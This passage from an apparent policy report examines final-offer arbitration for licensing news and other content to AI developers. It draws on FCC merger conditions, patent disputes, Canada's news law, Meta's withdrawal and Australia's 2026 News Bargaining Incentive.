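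Deciding the terms as a package also adds little pressure to settle. The standard deviation under separate decisions is $13.6m, as the table shows, only 3 per cent below the package figure. Powers's formula gives $12.8m because it treats the two awards as independent, but the same arbitrator leans the same way on both. Powers also assumes that both sides put the same money value on every term, which is unlikely for attribution or deletion.

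The best design for AI licences is probably a mixture in which the statute would fix the routine terms, the arbitrator would decide which uses the licence covers, and the two sides would then each name a price. In the exclusivity example, both sides would be pricing the same grounding licence, so an ill-judged demand could not result in the developer getting training rights. American television has used a similar procedure.

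### Television channels

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has attached arbitration conditions to several media mergers. In 2003 it let News Corp, the owner of the Fox network, buy control of the satellite broadcaster DirecTV. Rivals feared that News Corp would price its regional sports channels out of their reach, according to TV Technology's *FCC Grants Conditional Approval to News Corp/Hughes Merger*. For six years, News Corp had to accept final-offer arbitration over fees for local Fox stations and regional sports channels, and it could not withdraw either during a dispute (PBS, 2003). According to the FCC's summary, this protection did not cover distributors that had never carried the programming. The FCC lifted the last conditions after News Corp sold its DirecTV stake to Liberty (Next TV, *FCC Removes Final Conditions To News Corp.'s Purchase Of Hughes' DirecTV Stake*).

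The FCC's rules for a 2011 merger, in which the cable company Comcast took control of NBCUniversal, are much more detailed. Under the FCC's *Conditions* (2011), a distributor that could not agree terms with NBCUniversal could demand arbitration, and NBCUniversal had to take part. Several of the rules would transfer directly to an AI scheme:

- Each offer was a complete three-year contract, and neither side could add other programming to it.
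- The offers stayed sealed until both had arrived.
- Either side could accept the other's offer at any time before the arbitration ended, which made it a binding contract.
- The arbitrator could not consider what the parties had offered before the arbitration.
- The arbitrator could order either party to produce its other programming contracts, even confidential ones.

Under the ban on considering earlier offers, a concession made in negotiation could no longer count against a party at the hearing. This removes one of the conditions that Bloom and Cavanagh thought necessary for the chilling effect. The right to accept the other side's offer is better than the Australian rule, under which the parties can no longer end the arbitration by agreement once either has handed over information.

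For online video services, the FCC split the case into two stages when the parties disagreed about scope. The arbitrator first decided which programmes the service could claim, again by choosing between two proposals. The parties then submitted contracts for those programmes, and the arbitrator chose the one closer to fair market value.

Project Concord, a start-up, was the first online service to use this procedure. In June 2012, the arbitrator found its offer closer to market value than NBCUniversal's, according to the Department of Justice's *First Annual Report* (2012). NBCUniversal had argued that licensing some programmes would breach its contracts with other companies, and the arbitrator held that it had not proved this. However, Project Concord had to indemnify NBCUniversal if anyone sued NBCUniversal for licensing rights it did not have. A second online service had given notice of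 arbitration and then reached an agreement. Two cases are too few to measure the effect of the threat of arbitration.

Both sides appealed, and the dispute moved from the price to the scope of the licence. The Benton Institute's *FCC Says First-Year Films Are Covered By Comcast/NBCU OVD Condition* reports that the regulator kept films less than a year old in the licence, but excluded programmes whose supply would breach certain exclusive contracts common in the industry. A newspaper archive has the same problem, because it contains agency reports and freelance photographs that the newspaper may have no right to license. If a review removes part of an archive after the arbitrator has chosen a complete contract, the price no longer matches the content. The parties can avoid this by settling ownership first or naming a price per use.

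The television rules allowed distributors to demand arbitration against content owners, because regulators feared that owners would withhold programmes. In AI licensing, by contrast, it is usually the content owner who wants to get the developer to negotiate, and the developer may already hold copies of everything in dispute. A rule that keeps content available during the case would therefore help a developer more than a publisher unless it also required payment.

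### Turner's offer and the objections to it

In a later American case, a company volunteered for arbitration. The Justice Department sued to stop AT&T, which owned DirecTV, from buying Time Warner, whose Turner subsidiary ran CNN and other channels. The department argued that the merged company would raise Turner's fees to DirecTV's rivals or threaten them with a blackout. Soon after the suit, Turner sent distributors an irrevocable seven-year offer of final-offer arbitration. A distributor could keep the channels on its existing terms during arbitration, according to CPR's *US Ct of Appeals Relies on Baseball Arbitration Structure to Reject DOJ*.

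The department lost. Justia's *United States v. AT&T Inc* (2019) summarises the appeal court's view that the government's model of price rises did not account for Turner's offer. Next TV's *AT&T-Time Warner* quotes small cable operators who called the offer flawed, because it left out HBO, but still an essential part of the deal. Thompson, an economist, notes that neither side had modelled prices under arbitration.

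The economist Carl Shapiro had set out the case against the offer in a 2018 report for the Department of Justice. He argued that the merger would still give AT&T a reason to raise Turner's fees, and that it would now do so through higher final offers. His other objections apply to AI licensing almost word for word:

- Arbitrators look backwards, because their only benchmarks are past contracts, and new kinds of rights have none.
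- If one deal for a new right becomes the benchmark for later ones, the company may refuse to make the first deal.
- Turner knew more than the distributors, and both sides had to submit offers before they could see each other's evidence.
- A company can sign first with customers that are unwilling or unable to use arbitration, and then present those contracts as evidence of the market price.

An AI developer could use the tactic in the last objection by signing a dozen small publishers cheaply and presenting their contracts at a hearing against a large one. An arbitrator could counter this tactic by giving little weight to deals with publishers that had no access to arbitration. Letting the parties exchange evidence before they make offers, as the British scheme does, answers the objection about information.

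The fear of setting a benchmark is harder to remove. The FCC dealt with part of it in the Comcast case. An online service's contract with another studio could oblige NBCUniversal to supply similar programmes on equivalent terms, but the FCC capped the number of obligations that trial deals of six months or less could create. An AI scheme could go further and bar arbitrators from using short trial licences as evidence of price. Developers and publishers could then experiment without having their trial prices used against them in later arbitrations.

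### Patents in technical standards

Five years before Shapiro criticised Turner's offer, he and the law professor Mark Lemley had proposed final-offer arbitration for disputes over standard-essential patents. These patents cover technology that a product must use to follow a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones. Their owners usually promise the organisation that sets the standard to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and then fight over what that means.

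Lemley and Shapiro wanted standard-setting organisations to require patent owners to enter final-offer arbitration with any willing licensee. The owner could not seek a court order blocking that licensee's products. A manufacturer that refused arbitration would lose the benefit of the owner's promise. Both sides would therefore lose something by refusing, unlike in the Danish mediation.

Sidak's *Mandating Final-Offer Arbitration of FRAND Royalties for Standard-Essential Patents* (2014) urged the organisations to reject the idea. He did not object to voluntary arbitration, but he thought the case for making it compulsory lacked sufficient facts or data. The New Jersey and laboratory results suggest that it was fair to ask for evidence on the final-offer rule itself.

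Shapiro's two positions conflict less than they appear to, because arbitration served a different purpose in each case. When a patent owner has promised a fair licence, only the price remains open, and an arbitrator can set it. In the AT&T case, arbitration was meant to replace the competition that the merger might weaken. AI licensing resembles the patent case only if the law has already established that the developer must have a licence. Otherwise, the arbitrator is deciding whether the developer owes anything as well as how much.

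The patent proposal also relied on companies accepting arbitration when they joined the organisation. An AI developer that has not joined such an organisation can object that the state has imposed a private judge on it, so a compulsory scheme needs stronger safeguards in how it appoints arbitrators and reviews their decisions.

### Who decides and whether they may change an offer

The FCC required the arbitrator to be a lawyer with at least seven years in practice, experience of media contract disputes, and knowledge of the terms of retransmission deals. The FCC and the American Arbitration Association drew up the list of arbitrators together. Few people have comparable experience of AI licences, and most of those who do have presumably negotiated for one side. New Jersey's method, in which each side struck names from a list, would let publishers and developers remove the arbitrators they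 distrust most.

A panel of three would also make the award easier to predict. In the standard model, if three arbitrators reach their views independently and vote, the gap between the two sides' best offers shrinks by a third. If arbitrators' views of a fair licence fee have a median of $20m and a standard deviation of $4m, the offers move from about $15m and $25m to about $16.7m and $23.3m. The gap shrinks less if the members think alike, so a panel with a copyright lawyer, an economist and an engineer narrows it more than a panel of three lawyers. A panel costs more than a single arbitrator, who is probably enough for a small case.

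The Danish draft would let the ministry put a third offer before the arbitrator. An independent expert could narrow the gap between the parties' offers more simply by publishing an estimate before they name their figures. The arbitrator would still choose only between the parties' offers. If the estimate reduced the standard deviation of the expected award from $10m to $4m, the gap would fall from about $25m to $10m.

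If an arbitrator can change an unacceptable offer, as Australia allowed its panels to do to protect news and consumers, parties in package cases have less reason to leave out doubtful terms. For example, if the arbitrator could strike out the publisher's exclusivity demand and still award it $24m, the publisher would lose nothing by including the demand. It is safer to ban certain terms in advance, as the FCC did with other programming, and to reject any package that contains one. If both packages are unworkable, the arbitrator could return them once, with reasons, and ask for new ones.

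### Reasons, appeals and costs

An arbitrator who cannot change an offer can still explain the choice. In the Comcast case, the FCC required the arbitrator to give written findings and reasons, with a full version for those bound by confidentiality and a redacted version for anyone who asked. For AI licences, the redacted version should at least give the valuation method and the weight the arbitrator put on each term. Later parties could then estimate how much an exclusivity demand would count against them. Publishing the price as well would help them more, but it would add to fears that the award would set a benchmark.

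A federal judge who reviewed the Comcast settlement was uneasy that awards from the Justice Department's separate arbitration process could not be appealed, according to Next TV's *Judge Enters Comcast–NBCU Final Judgment, With His Own New OVD Condition*. The FCC's process allowed a full review. The FCC looked at the same evidence and had to choose between the same two offers, so an appeal could not turn the award into a compromise. The arbitrator had 90 days to decide, and the FCC's Media Bureau then had 60 days to review the decision, or 120 with an extension. The review of Project Concord's award took the full 120 days and ended about five months after the award.

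News loses much of its value in five months. The FCC made the award binding during an appeal and, where possible, backdated it to the end of the previous contract. Distributors asking for programmes for the first time could carry them on NBCUniversal's proposed terms during the case, and the parties corrected the payments afterwards. In an AI case, the developer could pay its own final offer from the day the publisher gave notice. If the developer offered $15m a year, the publisher won with $24m a year and the case took nine months, the developer would owe another $6.75m and would have gained nothing by delaying.

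The rule on who pays for arbitration matters most to small publishers. Before the Comcast merger, small cable operators objected that arbitration would not help them, Eggerton reported in *Comcast/NBCU:ACA Says Baseball-Style Arbitration Condition is No Help*. Under the final conditions, a distributor with 600,000 or fewer subscribers could recover its legal fees and arbitration costs if it won, and did not have to pay Comcast's if it lost. Otherwise, each side normally paid its own costs. In Project Concord's case, the arbitrator refused to award costs to either side because neither had behaved improperly.

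The small-distributor rule also narrows the gap between offers. If the developer must pay the publisher's $1m of costs whenever the publisher wins, both sides have $1m more at stake in the arbitrator's choice, and in the standard model the gap shrinks by the same $1m. But the rule does not make every small claim worth bringing. Suppose a local paper asks for 700,000 kroner, the developer offers 300,000, and a hearing costs each side 2 million. Even if the developer repays its costs after a win, the paper needs a 71 per cent chance of winning to expect to receive more than it spends.

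### Grouping similar claims

Two hundred local papers with claims of about 500,000 kroner each claim 100 million kroner in total. Separate hearings, at 2 million kroner a side, would cost 800 million. Making hearings very cheap brings too many cases, as happened with the millions of American medical disputes. Papers with similar claims therefore need to share a case.

Under the FCC's rules, distributors with up to 1.5 million subscribers could appoint an agent to bargain for them, and NBCUniversal could not refuse to negotiate with it. The agent had to name its members when it gave notice of arbitration, and the award bound all of them. Members still under an old contract joined the new one when the old one expired. In Britain, section 40 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* mentions "joined" and "grouped" third parties and lets the CMA revise the list of them after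 the process has started. Publishers may not have to present a joint licence as a single transaction, then, although section 38 alone suggests they would.

A group of papers also has to name one price, even though an assistant uses some members' articles much more than others'. It could propose a rate instead of a lump sum, such as a fee per thousand answers that cite a member's article. The arbitrator would choose between the group's rate and the developer's, and each paper's payment would depend on its citations in the audited logs. Members that refuse to allow training on their articles could join a grounding case without giving up anything else.

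Paying out the money also costs the group something. Smith reports that the American collective for streaming royalties spends about 3 per cent on administration and the songwriters' society ASCAP about 10 per cent, while some start-ups in AI licensing are rumoured to ask for 25 to 50 per cent. On an award of 100 million kroner, these rates range from 3 million to as much as 50 million. She recommends that collecting societies distribute money according to actual use wherever they can measure it, and that their members have the right to audit them. A developer's logs make it possible to measure use for grounding but not for training.

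## Preparing for a company that withdraws

An award for future use is worth nothing if the developer stops using the content. A developer that finds the arbitrator's price too high can do that, or it can stop offering the service in that country, as Apple did with its news app in Denmark.

If a developer can withdraw after the award, a publisher can't get more than its content is worth to the developer, however highly the arbitrator values it. Suppose, in the standard model, that the arbitrator's preferred award for a grounding licence has a median of $20m and a standard deviation of $4m, as before, but the developer would drop the publisher's articles rather than pay more than $12m a year. The developer offers $3m. If the publisher asks for $25m, it wins 93 per cent of the time, but the developer then leaves and the publisher gets nothing. Its average receipt is about $0.2m, all from the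 cases it loses. If it asks for $12m, it wins almost every time and the developer pays.

A publisher whose customer withdraws after a $25m award can still offer a lower price, but the two sides are then bargaining without an arbitrator again. The final-offer rule makes withdrawal more likely because the arbitrator has to choose between $3m and $25m. A conventional arbitrator who suspected that $25m would end the relationship could award $12m.

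The developer's limit depends on what it could use instead. In the earlier example of Google and two newspapers, a newspaper that bargains alone can't win more than A$5m a year if Google is free to drop it and keep the other.

### Canada's Online News Act

Canada copied much of Australia's design in its Online News Act of 2023. The Act gives a platform and a group of publishers 90 days to negotiate and 120 days for mediation. If they still disagree, a panel has 45 days to choose one side's final offer. The Act covers large platforms that make news available to people in Canada, whereas the Australian code covers only companies that a minister designates. A platform that carries no news in Canada therefore does not have to negotiate.

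Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. The Online News Act forbids platforms to discriminate unjustly between publishers, but Meta blocked them all. Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in 2024 that the law had produced no revenue from Meta and that the results for Canadian outlets were strongly negative.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, measured the effects of the block after a year. Canadian outlets had lost about 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and had not made up for it on other platforms. About 30 per cent of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Users of the two platforms saw news about 11 million fewer times a day, and most Canadians did not know that news was blocked.

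Eisenach estimated that Facebook referrals were worth 1 to 1.5 per cent of European publishers' revenue, which suggests that large newspapers lost little money even if their engagement fell. A local outlet that reached most of its readers through a Facebook page probably lost far more.

The block seems to have done Meta very little harm. Meta (2026) reports that Facebook's daily and monthly users in Canada increased afterwards and that time spent on the platform kept growing. Meta has an interest in saying so, but it also says that an independent analysis by Reuters reached the same conclusion.

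Google also threatened to remove news, but after negotiating with the government it agreed in November 2023 to pay C$100m a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single organisation that distributes the money to news businesses. In return, the broadcasting regulator exempted it from the Act's bargaining process for five years from October 2024. Canadian officials had estimated that the draft rules would cost Google C$172m a year and Meta C$62m, so news businesses got about 43 per cent of the expected total.

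Because Google was exempt and Meta no longer carried news, Canadian publishers had no large platform to take to arbitration. The final-offer clause may have helped persuade Google to negotiate, as a similar threat did in Australia, but Google and the government negotiated the sum themselves, and the possibility that Google would leave helped keep it down.

### Meta leaves its Australian deals

Meta's Australian contracts began to expire soon after the Canadian block. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew them, and in April it closed Facebook News, the section of the app that carried publishers' articles. Meta said the section's daily users had already fallen by more than 80 per cent.

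The Treasurer could have answered by designating Meta, which would have let registered publishers demand arbitration. But that year Meta told a parliamentary hearing that it might block news links in Australia again. If it had, publishers would have lost their Facebook traffic without gaining any payment, as in Canada.

Facebook's 2021 block lasted only days, so Meta learned little from it about operating without news. By 2024 the company had months of data from Canada, and the threat of designation probably worried it much less. Google kept paying, but the Public Interest Journalism Initiative (PIJI) reported that Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian publisher Man of Many, described Google's current arrangements as short renewals on reduced terms.

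### Australia's charge on platforms without deals

The Australian government responded with the News Bargaining Incentive, which took effect on 27 August 2026. It charges large platforms a percentage of their Australian advertising revenue, whether or not they carry news, and lets them reduce the charge by paying news publishers. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* describes it as closing a loophole that let platforms avoid the 2021 code by withdrawing news.

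The rate is 2.75 per cent. The April 2026 draft proposed 2.25 per cent of all Australian revenue. The government then narrowed the base to digital advertising and raised the rate to 2.5 per cent. An amendment on the day of the vote raised it again, so some reports of the law's passage give the wrong figure.

According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a corporate group has to pay the charge if it runs a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia, or a search service with more than 10 million, and earns more than A$250m a year from advertising on those services in Australia. Ministers expected this to cover Google, Meta and TikTok, and perhaps LinkedIn. The charge comes on top of corporate income tax, and companies cannot deduct it, according to the Australian Taxation Office.

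Each dollar a platform pays to a large news group takes A$1.50 off the charge, and each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one, with turnover below about A$50m, takes off A$2. The platform gets no reduction unless it has new spending with at least eight news groups that year, and no single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge. The table applies these rules to an invented platform with A$4bn of Australian advertising revenue.

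| Platform's choice, in A$m | Paid to publishers | Charge still due | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Deals with seven large news groups | 70 | 110 | 180 |
| Deals with eight large news groups | 73.3 | 0 | 73.3 |
| Deals with eight small or medium-sized groups | 55 | 0 | 55 |

A platform that thinks news is worthless to it still saves A$36.7m by signing eight large groups. Stopping at seven deals has a severe effect, because spending in a year with too few deals doesn't count in that year or any later one. The eight contracts need not be equal. Deals with four large groups, at A$18.3m each, could offset the whole charge, and the platform could sign four others for much less. The law's rules against avoiding the charge might apply to plainly token contracts.

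Any part of the charge that platforms don't offset with deals goes to news businesses through a separate payments scheme. One-tenth supports the Australian Associated Press newswire and very small publishers. The rest goes to registered publishers in proportion to their editorial staff, with extra weight for smaller and regional ones, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The charge applies retroactively from 1 January 2025, when some platforms had few deals to offset it, so the first payments could be large.

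At a press conference in early August, Australia's assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, estimated that deals would bring publishers A$200m to A$250m a year, and that platforms would pay A$350m to A$400m if they signed none. He was using the 2.5 per cent rate. The final rate would raise the amount due without deals to between A$385m and A$440m. The deals would only restore roughly what publishers had received under the 2021 code.

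Final-offer arbitration lets a publisher make a platform pay for the publisher's content at a price an outsider has judged. The Incentive fixes roughly how much each platform must spend and lets the platform choose the recipients, without anyone assessing what an article is worth. A publisher that wants more than others has little leverage, because the platform gets the same reduction in its charge by paying another publisher. The 2021 code still exists, and UTS (2026), in a commentary on the draft, explained that payments an arbitrator ordered under the code would also reduce the charge. A designated platform would then have less reason to drop news, because doing so would no longer free it from paying.

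### Whether the Australian law covers AI chatbots

The final law, like the draft, leaves out services such as ChatGPT. According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a search service counts only if it "neither solely nor primarily" uses large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. It still counts if it merely uses them to summarise or interpret search results, so Google's AI Overviews don't take its search engine out of the scheme.

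It is unclear whether the law covers an assistant that searches the web and then writes an answer. KPMG's summary says the law excludes AI services that generate answers without an underlying internet search. The "primarily" test points towards excluding assistants that do search as well. The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* treats all AI companies as outside the scheme.

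Deleting the exclusion would not be enough to cover AI developers. The charge applies only to advertising revenue, so a developer that earned only subscription revenue would owe nothing, however many Australians used its assistant.

Mulino said the government had "consciously separated this mechanism from AI" because a process led by the Attorney-General was dealing with copyright. Edward Hurcombe, a media researcher who had recommended including AI platforms, pointed out in RMIT's *News Bargaining Incentive overhaul delivers wins for smaller publishers* that they were still missing. Meta objects that the exclusion gives AI search services an unfair advantage over companies that have to pay.

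### Objections from Washington and the platforms

The White House attacked the draft within days of its publication, and its spokesperson promised to defend American technology companies from digital services taxes and "other forms of foreign extortion" (Gray, 2026, *'Foreign Extortion', White House takes aim at News Bargaining Incentive*). A digital services tax applies to what an online company earns from users in a country, even if it has few staff or assets there. After the law passed, some Republicans called for retaliation against Australia. Gao (2026), in *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*, agrees that the scheme looks very much like such a tax, but notes that international tax rules about a century old give Australia only a limited claim on profits that foreign companies earn from Australian users.

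The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, makes the most specific legal case against Australia's scheme in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). The trade agreement between Australia and the United States forbids either country to make an advantage, such as tax relief, depend on buying domestic content, but platforms can reduce the charge only by paying Australian news businesses. The CCIA also argues that the scheme treats American suppliers worse than similar Australian ones, and that a charge on platforms without news has no real connection to any benefit from news.

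The last objection is hard to meet, because if the charge ended when a platform dropped news, platforms could again avoid paying by withdrawing. Australia could meet the domestic-content objection by dropping the reductions for signing deals and distributing all the money itself. The Centre for Media Transition at UTS preferred such a tax, which would be simpler. But platforms would then have no reason to sign deals, and the complaint about discrimination would remain, since all the companies the government expects to pay are foreign. The Australian government replies that the thresholds apply equally to companies from any country and that the law is consistent with the agreement.

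Meta calls the charge a retroactive tax on gross revenue. According to The Next Web, Meta had not carried out its threat to leave when the law passed. Mulino said that several companies were waiting for the final text before negotiating. A deal counts only if the platform finalises it before its financial reporting period ends, which for Google's parent company and Meta is 31 December. The first returns are due by the same date, and a company must pay within 21 days of its assessment.

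### How an AI developer could leave

A social network that wants to stop carrying news has to block links that its users post. An AI developer can withdraw more easily because it chooses which sites its assistant searches. It can remove one newspaper and keep the rest, and most users would not notice. Mobius and colleagues found that other publishers usually carry the same facts. A newspaper that wins a high award on its own should therefore expect the developer to replace it.

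A country's whole press is harder to replace than a single publisher, so a collective organisation such as DPCMO has more bargaining room than any of its members. The developer could still use foreign coverage, which may be good enough for a Danish election but not for a Danish council meeting.

A developer could also close its assistant in one country. The profit it would lose there is the most that all the country's content owners can win together. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 150 million kroner a year in Denmark, and separate arbitrators award 80 million to the press, 50 million to music companies and 40 million to book publishers. Each award might be reasonable on its own, but together they exceed the profit by 20 million. An arbitrator therefore needs to know what the developer already owes other owners in the same country.

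A developer has more reason to leave a country if it fears that an award there will set prices elsewhere. The EU has about 75 times as many people as Denmark, so if a Danish award of 100 million kroner a year became the benchmark for the whole EU, it would imply payments of 7.5 billion a year. The developer might give up a profitable Danish business to avoid that. Purcell made a similar point about Australia, saying that no platform would trade "a global precedent for a discount here".

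If a developer that has already trained on an archive stops paying, it keeps what the model learned, and the owner has nothing left to withhold. The developer can also train its next model abroad, where a national award would not apply unless the law includes a rule like the one the Danish expert group proposed.

### Testing the remedies

Lawmakers have four main ways to respond, and each covers different exits.

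| Remedy | Developer drops one publisher | Developer drops all news | Developer closes the service in the country | Developer has already trained on the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to carry | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on retaliation | Prevents it if it is a punishment | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Levy on those without deals | Little effect | Makes it costly | No effect, once revenue stops | Collects money, but not for that use |
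| Payment for past use | Earlier debt remains | Earlier debt remains | Earlier debt remains, but is harder to collect | Covers it |

A duty to carry would require the developer to keep using the publisher's articles at the price the arbitrator set. Such a duty is difficult to define for an AI assistant. The developer could keep a newspaper's site among those the assistant searches at almost no cost if the assistant never chose its pages. Requiring a minimum number of citations would make answers worse whenever another source was better. The duty would also remove the developer's main protection against an excessive award, since it would have to either pay or leave the country.

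A temporary restriction on withdrawal, like the American rule that kept News Corp's channels available during a dispute, is more workable than a permanent one. An AI scheme could require the developer to keep treating the publisher's pages as before until the award, while paying the amount in its own final offer. The publisher would keep its readers during the case, and the developer could still leave afterwards.

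A ban on retaliation, like Britain's rule against demoting publishers that opt out of Google's AI features, would stop a developer from punishing a publisher for starting a case. An arbitrator could use the assistant's logs to enforce the ban. If a newspaper's citations fell by 90 per cent in the month after it filed, while those of similar newspapers held steady, the developer would have to explain why.

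It is harder to decide how the ban should apply after an award, because a developer that stops buying when the price is too high is behaving like any other customer. If the law still forbids it to drop only the winner, it must either pay or drop every publisher. In the two-newspaper example, this raises the cost of leaving from A$5m to A$60m, which greatly strengthens each newspaper's position. But Meta faced a similar choice in Canada and dropped every publisher, including those that had asked for nothing. A ban on selective withdrawal is therefore a reasonable risk only where the developer would lose a great deal without any news.

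A levy makes withdrawing less attractive by charging for it. The developer that would pay at most $12m for a grounding licence would pay up to $18m if it also faced a $6m charge that it could avoid only by reaching a deal with this publisher. Under Australia's rules, though, the developer could avoid the charge by signing eight other publishers, so this publisher could still get no more than $12m. Such a levy raises what the industry as a whole can expect, but does much less for any one publisher. A collective organisation that represented nearly the whole press would get most of the benefit.

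A government would also have to choose a different base for an AI levy. A levy on revenue from the assistant itself, including subscriptions, would cover developers that sell no advertising. It would miss a company that sells its model to other businesses, unless the law also charged those businesses. Australia abandoned a charge on all revenue partly because it would have discouraged platforms from expanding their other activities there. A small country that was the only one to adopt a levy would also face American retaliation on its own.

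Of the four, only payment for past use covers training that has already happened. The arbitrator should set it as a separate sum. Suppose a publisher's $20m award includes $8m for copies the developer has already made. The developer can avoid the full $20m by withdrawing if the award is a single fee for the coming year, but only $12m if the $8m is a separate debt.

The developer may not owe anything for past use, though. In a country where training needs no permission, a new charge for old copying would face the same objection Meta makes to the Australian law, that it taxes conduct from before the law existed. For grounding, the scheme could count use from the day the publisher gives notice, with the logs as proof. For training, it could charge an annual fee for as long as the developer sells a model trained on the archive. The developer could end that fee by retiring the model, but it would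 then need a licence to train the next one on the archive.

A publisher will have trouble collecting the money if the developer has closed its local service and has no assets in the country. The Danish draft caps its fine at 10 per cent of turnover in Denmark, so the fine would shrink to almost nothing within a year or so of the company's departure. Requiring the developer to pay the amount of its final offer into an account at the start of the case would secure part of the debt, but the publisher would have to pursue the rest in a foreign court.

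## Which deals get struck and who is left out

If the threat of arbitration works as it did in Australia, content owners will get most of their money from deals that companies sign to avoid an award. The companies then have a large say in who gets paid.

### How a company chooses whom to pay

Under Australia's 2021 code, a platform that signed a publisher also reduced its chance of designation. In the earlier example, designation would cost a platform A$200m a year and its existing deals cost A$70m, so each percentage-point cut in that chance saves it about A$1.3m a year. A newspaper group that could cut the chance by ten points, perhaps by ending a campaign against the platform, could ask for up to A$13m on top of the commercial value of its articles. A city guide that could cut it by a twentieth of a point could ask for only A$65,000 extra, which might not cover the cost of negotiating.

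This reasoning suggests that a platform will sign the largest and most influential publishers first, stop when it feels safe, and want secret contracts that pay a lump sum. Every other publisher could base its demands on a published rate per article or per journalist, but would learn little from a lump sum covering several products, even if it leaked.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Australia pressured Google and Facebook to pay for journalism* credits the code's success partly to Australia's heavily concentrated media market. A few contracts there can cover most of the country's journalists. The same number of contracts would leave more of the press unpaid in a country with many independent newspapers.

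### Who signed in Australia

The Australian Treasury listed the publishers that had a deal with Google or Meta by 2022.

| Publishers with at least one deal | Signed with Google | Signed with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 9 major news businesses | 8 | 7 |
| 14 smaller news businesses | 14 | 5 |
| Country Press Australia, for regional papers | Yes | Yes |

The list leaves out publishers with no deal at all, so it does not show that Google signed every small publisher.

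Meta's choices fit the prediction fairly well. It signed deals with most of the major groups, including News Corp, Nine and the ABC, and with about a third of the smaller ones. It refused The Conversation and SBS, which is a public broadcaster like the ABC but smaller. Both complained that Meta had given no reason.

Google's deals are harder to explain as an attempt to avoid designation, because it signed The Conversation and Women's Agenda, neither of which could have had much influence on that decision. Google may have had more use for the content than Meta did. Private Media, which had deals with both companies, told a parliamentary committee that a search engine needs news to work properly and Meta does not, according to the Parliament of Australia's *News Media Bargaining Code*. Google may also have signed a few extra publishers as a precaution.

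Rod Sims, the former head of the competition regulator, writes in *Making tech giants pay for news was a success the first time* (2026) that Google did deals with virtually all relevant media companies and Meta with most. But Commercial Radio Australia told the Treasury that 90 per cent of commercial radio networks had been unable to reach a deal with Google, and 95 per cent with Meta. In December 2023, many smaller news businesses still had no deal with either platform, according to an Australian Treasury brief (2023). Both accounts can be true, because a few large companies employ most of the journalists.

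Counts of deals call for the same caution, because a platform can sign dozens of small contracts for less than it pays one national newspaper group. Jason Kint, who heads an American association of digital publishers, cited Sims in Press Gazette for the claim that about half of the deals were with very small publishers, but the parliamentary committee heard that most of the money went to long-established media groups.

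Google told the Treasury that some talks failed because niche lifestyle titles and city guides had "commercially unreasonable expectations". A final-offer panel would have tested whether those expectations were unreasonable, but Google had not been designated, so it could refuse a reasonable claim as easily as an inflated one.

Some publishers wanted the Treasurer to consider whom a platform had left out before deciding whether to designate it. The Treasury replied that he already could. It thought that naming favoured kinds of publisher in the law would raise concerns about press independence and might lead platforms to focus on those publishers. According to Crikey (2022), the Treasury's broader answer was that the code was not meant to redistribute money across the industry.

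The deals changed competition within the industry. Publishers without deals complained that rivals could now spend more on staff and technology. Man of Many, a men's lifestyle site, told the committee that it had met the tests for registration and was still largely excluded. Gray (2026) reported in *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* that Australia's 2026 levy law includes grants for outlets too small to register under the code.

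### What small publishers gained by bargaining together

Country Press Australia represented 81 publishers with 160 regional titles. In April 2021 the competition regulator, the ACCC, gave it interim permission to bargain for them as a group. By August Country Press Australia had agreed in principle to a three-year deal with Facebook, according to the ACCC's *Country Press Australia can collectively bargain with Google and Facebook*. Its representative, Andrew Schreyer, later told the parliamentary committee that some papers would not exist without the payments, though he could not say how large they were.

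A second group had 24 members, including multicultural, LGBTQI+ and arts publications. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, spent six months helping them negotiate with Google, Poynter (2022) reports. They could bargain together under a general exemption for outlets with revenue under A$10m a year. The foundation had notified the regulator that the group would bargain with both Google and Meta, but the Treasury's list shows a deal only with Google. Bargaining together made a deal cheaper to negotiate, but the group could not make Meta sign one because Meta had not been designated.

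Small publishers that did get deals may have done well for their size. Sims says that some received more per journalist than the larger companies, but he gives no figures, and the contracts are secret, so his claim cannot be checked. He also has a stake in the code's reputation, because he led the regulator that designed it. *News media bargaining codes* (Sandrini and Somogyi, 2026) cites his 2022 estimate that payments across the industry came to almost 20 per cent of the cost of journalists' salaries in Australia.

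### What the publishers spent the money on

The ABC promised to spend its net revenue from the deals on regional and rural reporting. By 2022 it had created 57 regional positions, with reporters in 19 places, ten of which had not had one before. Crikey put the ABC's payments at a reported A$12m a year. That would be about A$210,000 for each position, so the payments probably covered more than salaries.

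Guardian Australia added more than 40 journalists but told the Treasury that the deals did not pay for all of them. The deals gave its managers the confidence to hire sooner. Solstice Media, a smaller group, hired three journalists and upgraded its publishing software. Nine Entertainment also hired journalists, and decided on each investment based on its expected return.

All these accounts come from companies that wanted the payments to continue. The journalists' union complained to the parliamentary committee that nobody knew how much had gone to "newsrooms rather than boardrooms". The Treasury had decided not to require publishers to report how they used the money or to spend it on journalism. It regarded the payments as the price of content, not a public grant, and thought a publisher might secure its future better by paying off debt.

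### When payments lead to more news

The economists Luca Sandrini and Robert Somogyi used a mathematical model to study such payments. In their model, a platform and a news publisher compete for advertising. The platform wins it because an advertisement there is worth more to the advertiser, so the publisher has no reason to pay for extra reporting. If the platform pays the publisher a set rate for each unit of extra news, the publisher adds reporting until the next unit would cost more than the rate. Sandrini and Somogyi assume that a regulator could measure the amount of news, for example by the number of full-time journalists.

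In Sandrini and Somogyi's model, a lump sum does not have this effect, because the publisher keeps the same amount whatever it produces. They accept that a lump sum could work if the publisher had to show results before receiving the next payment.

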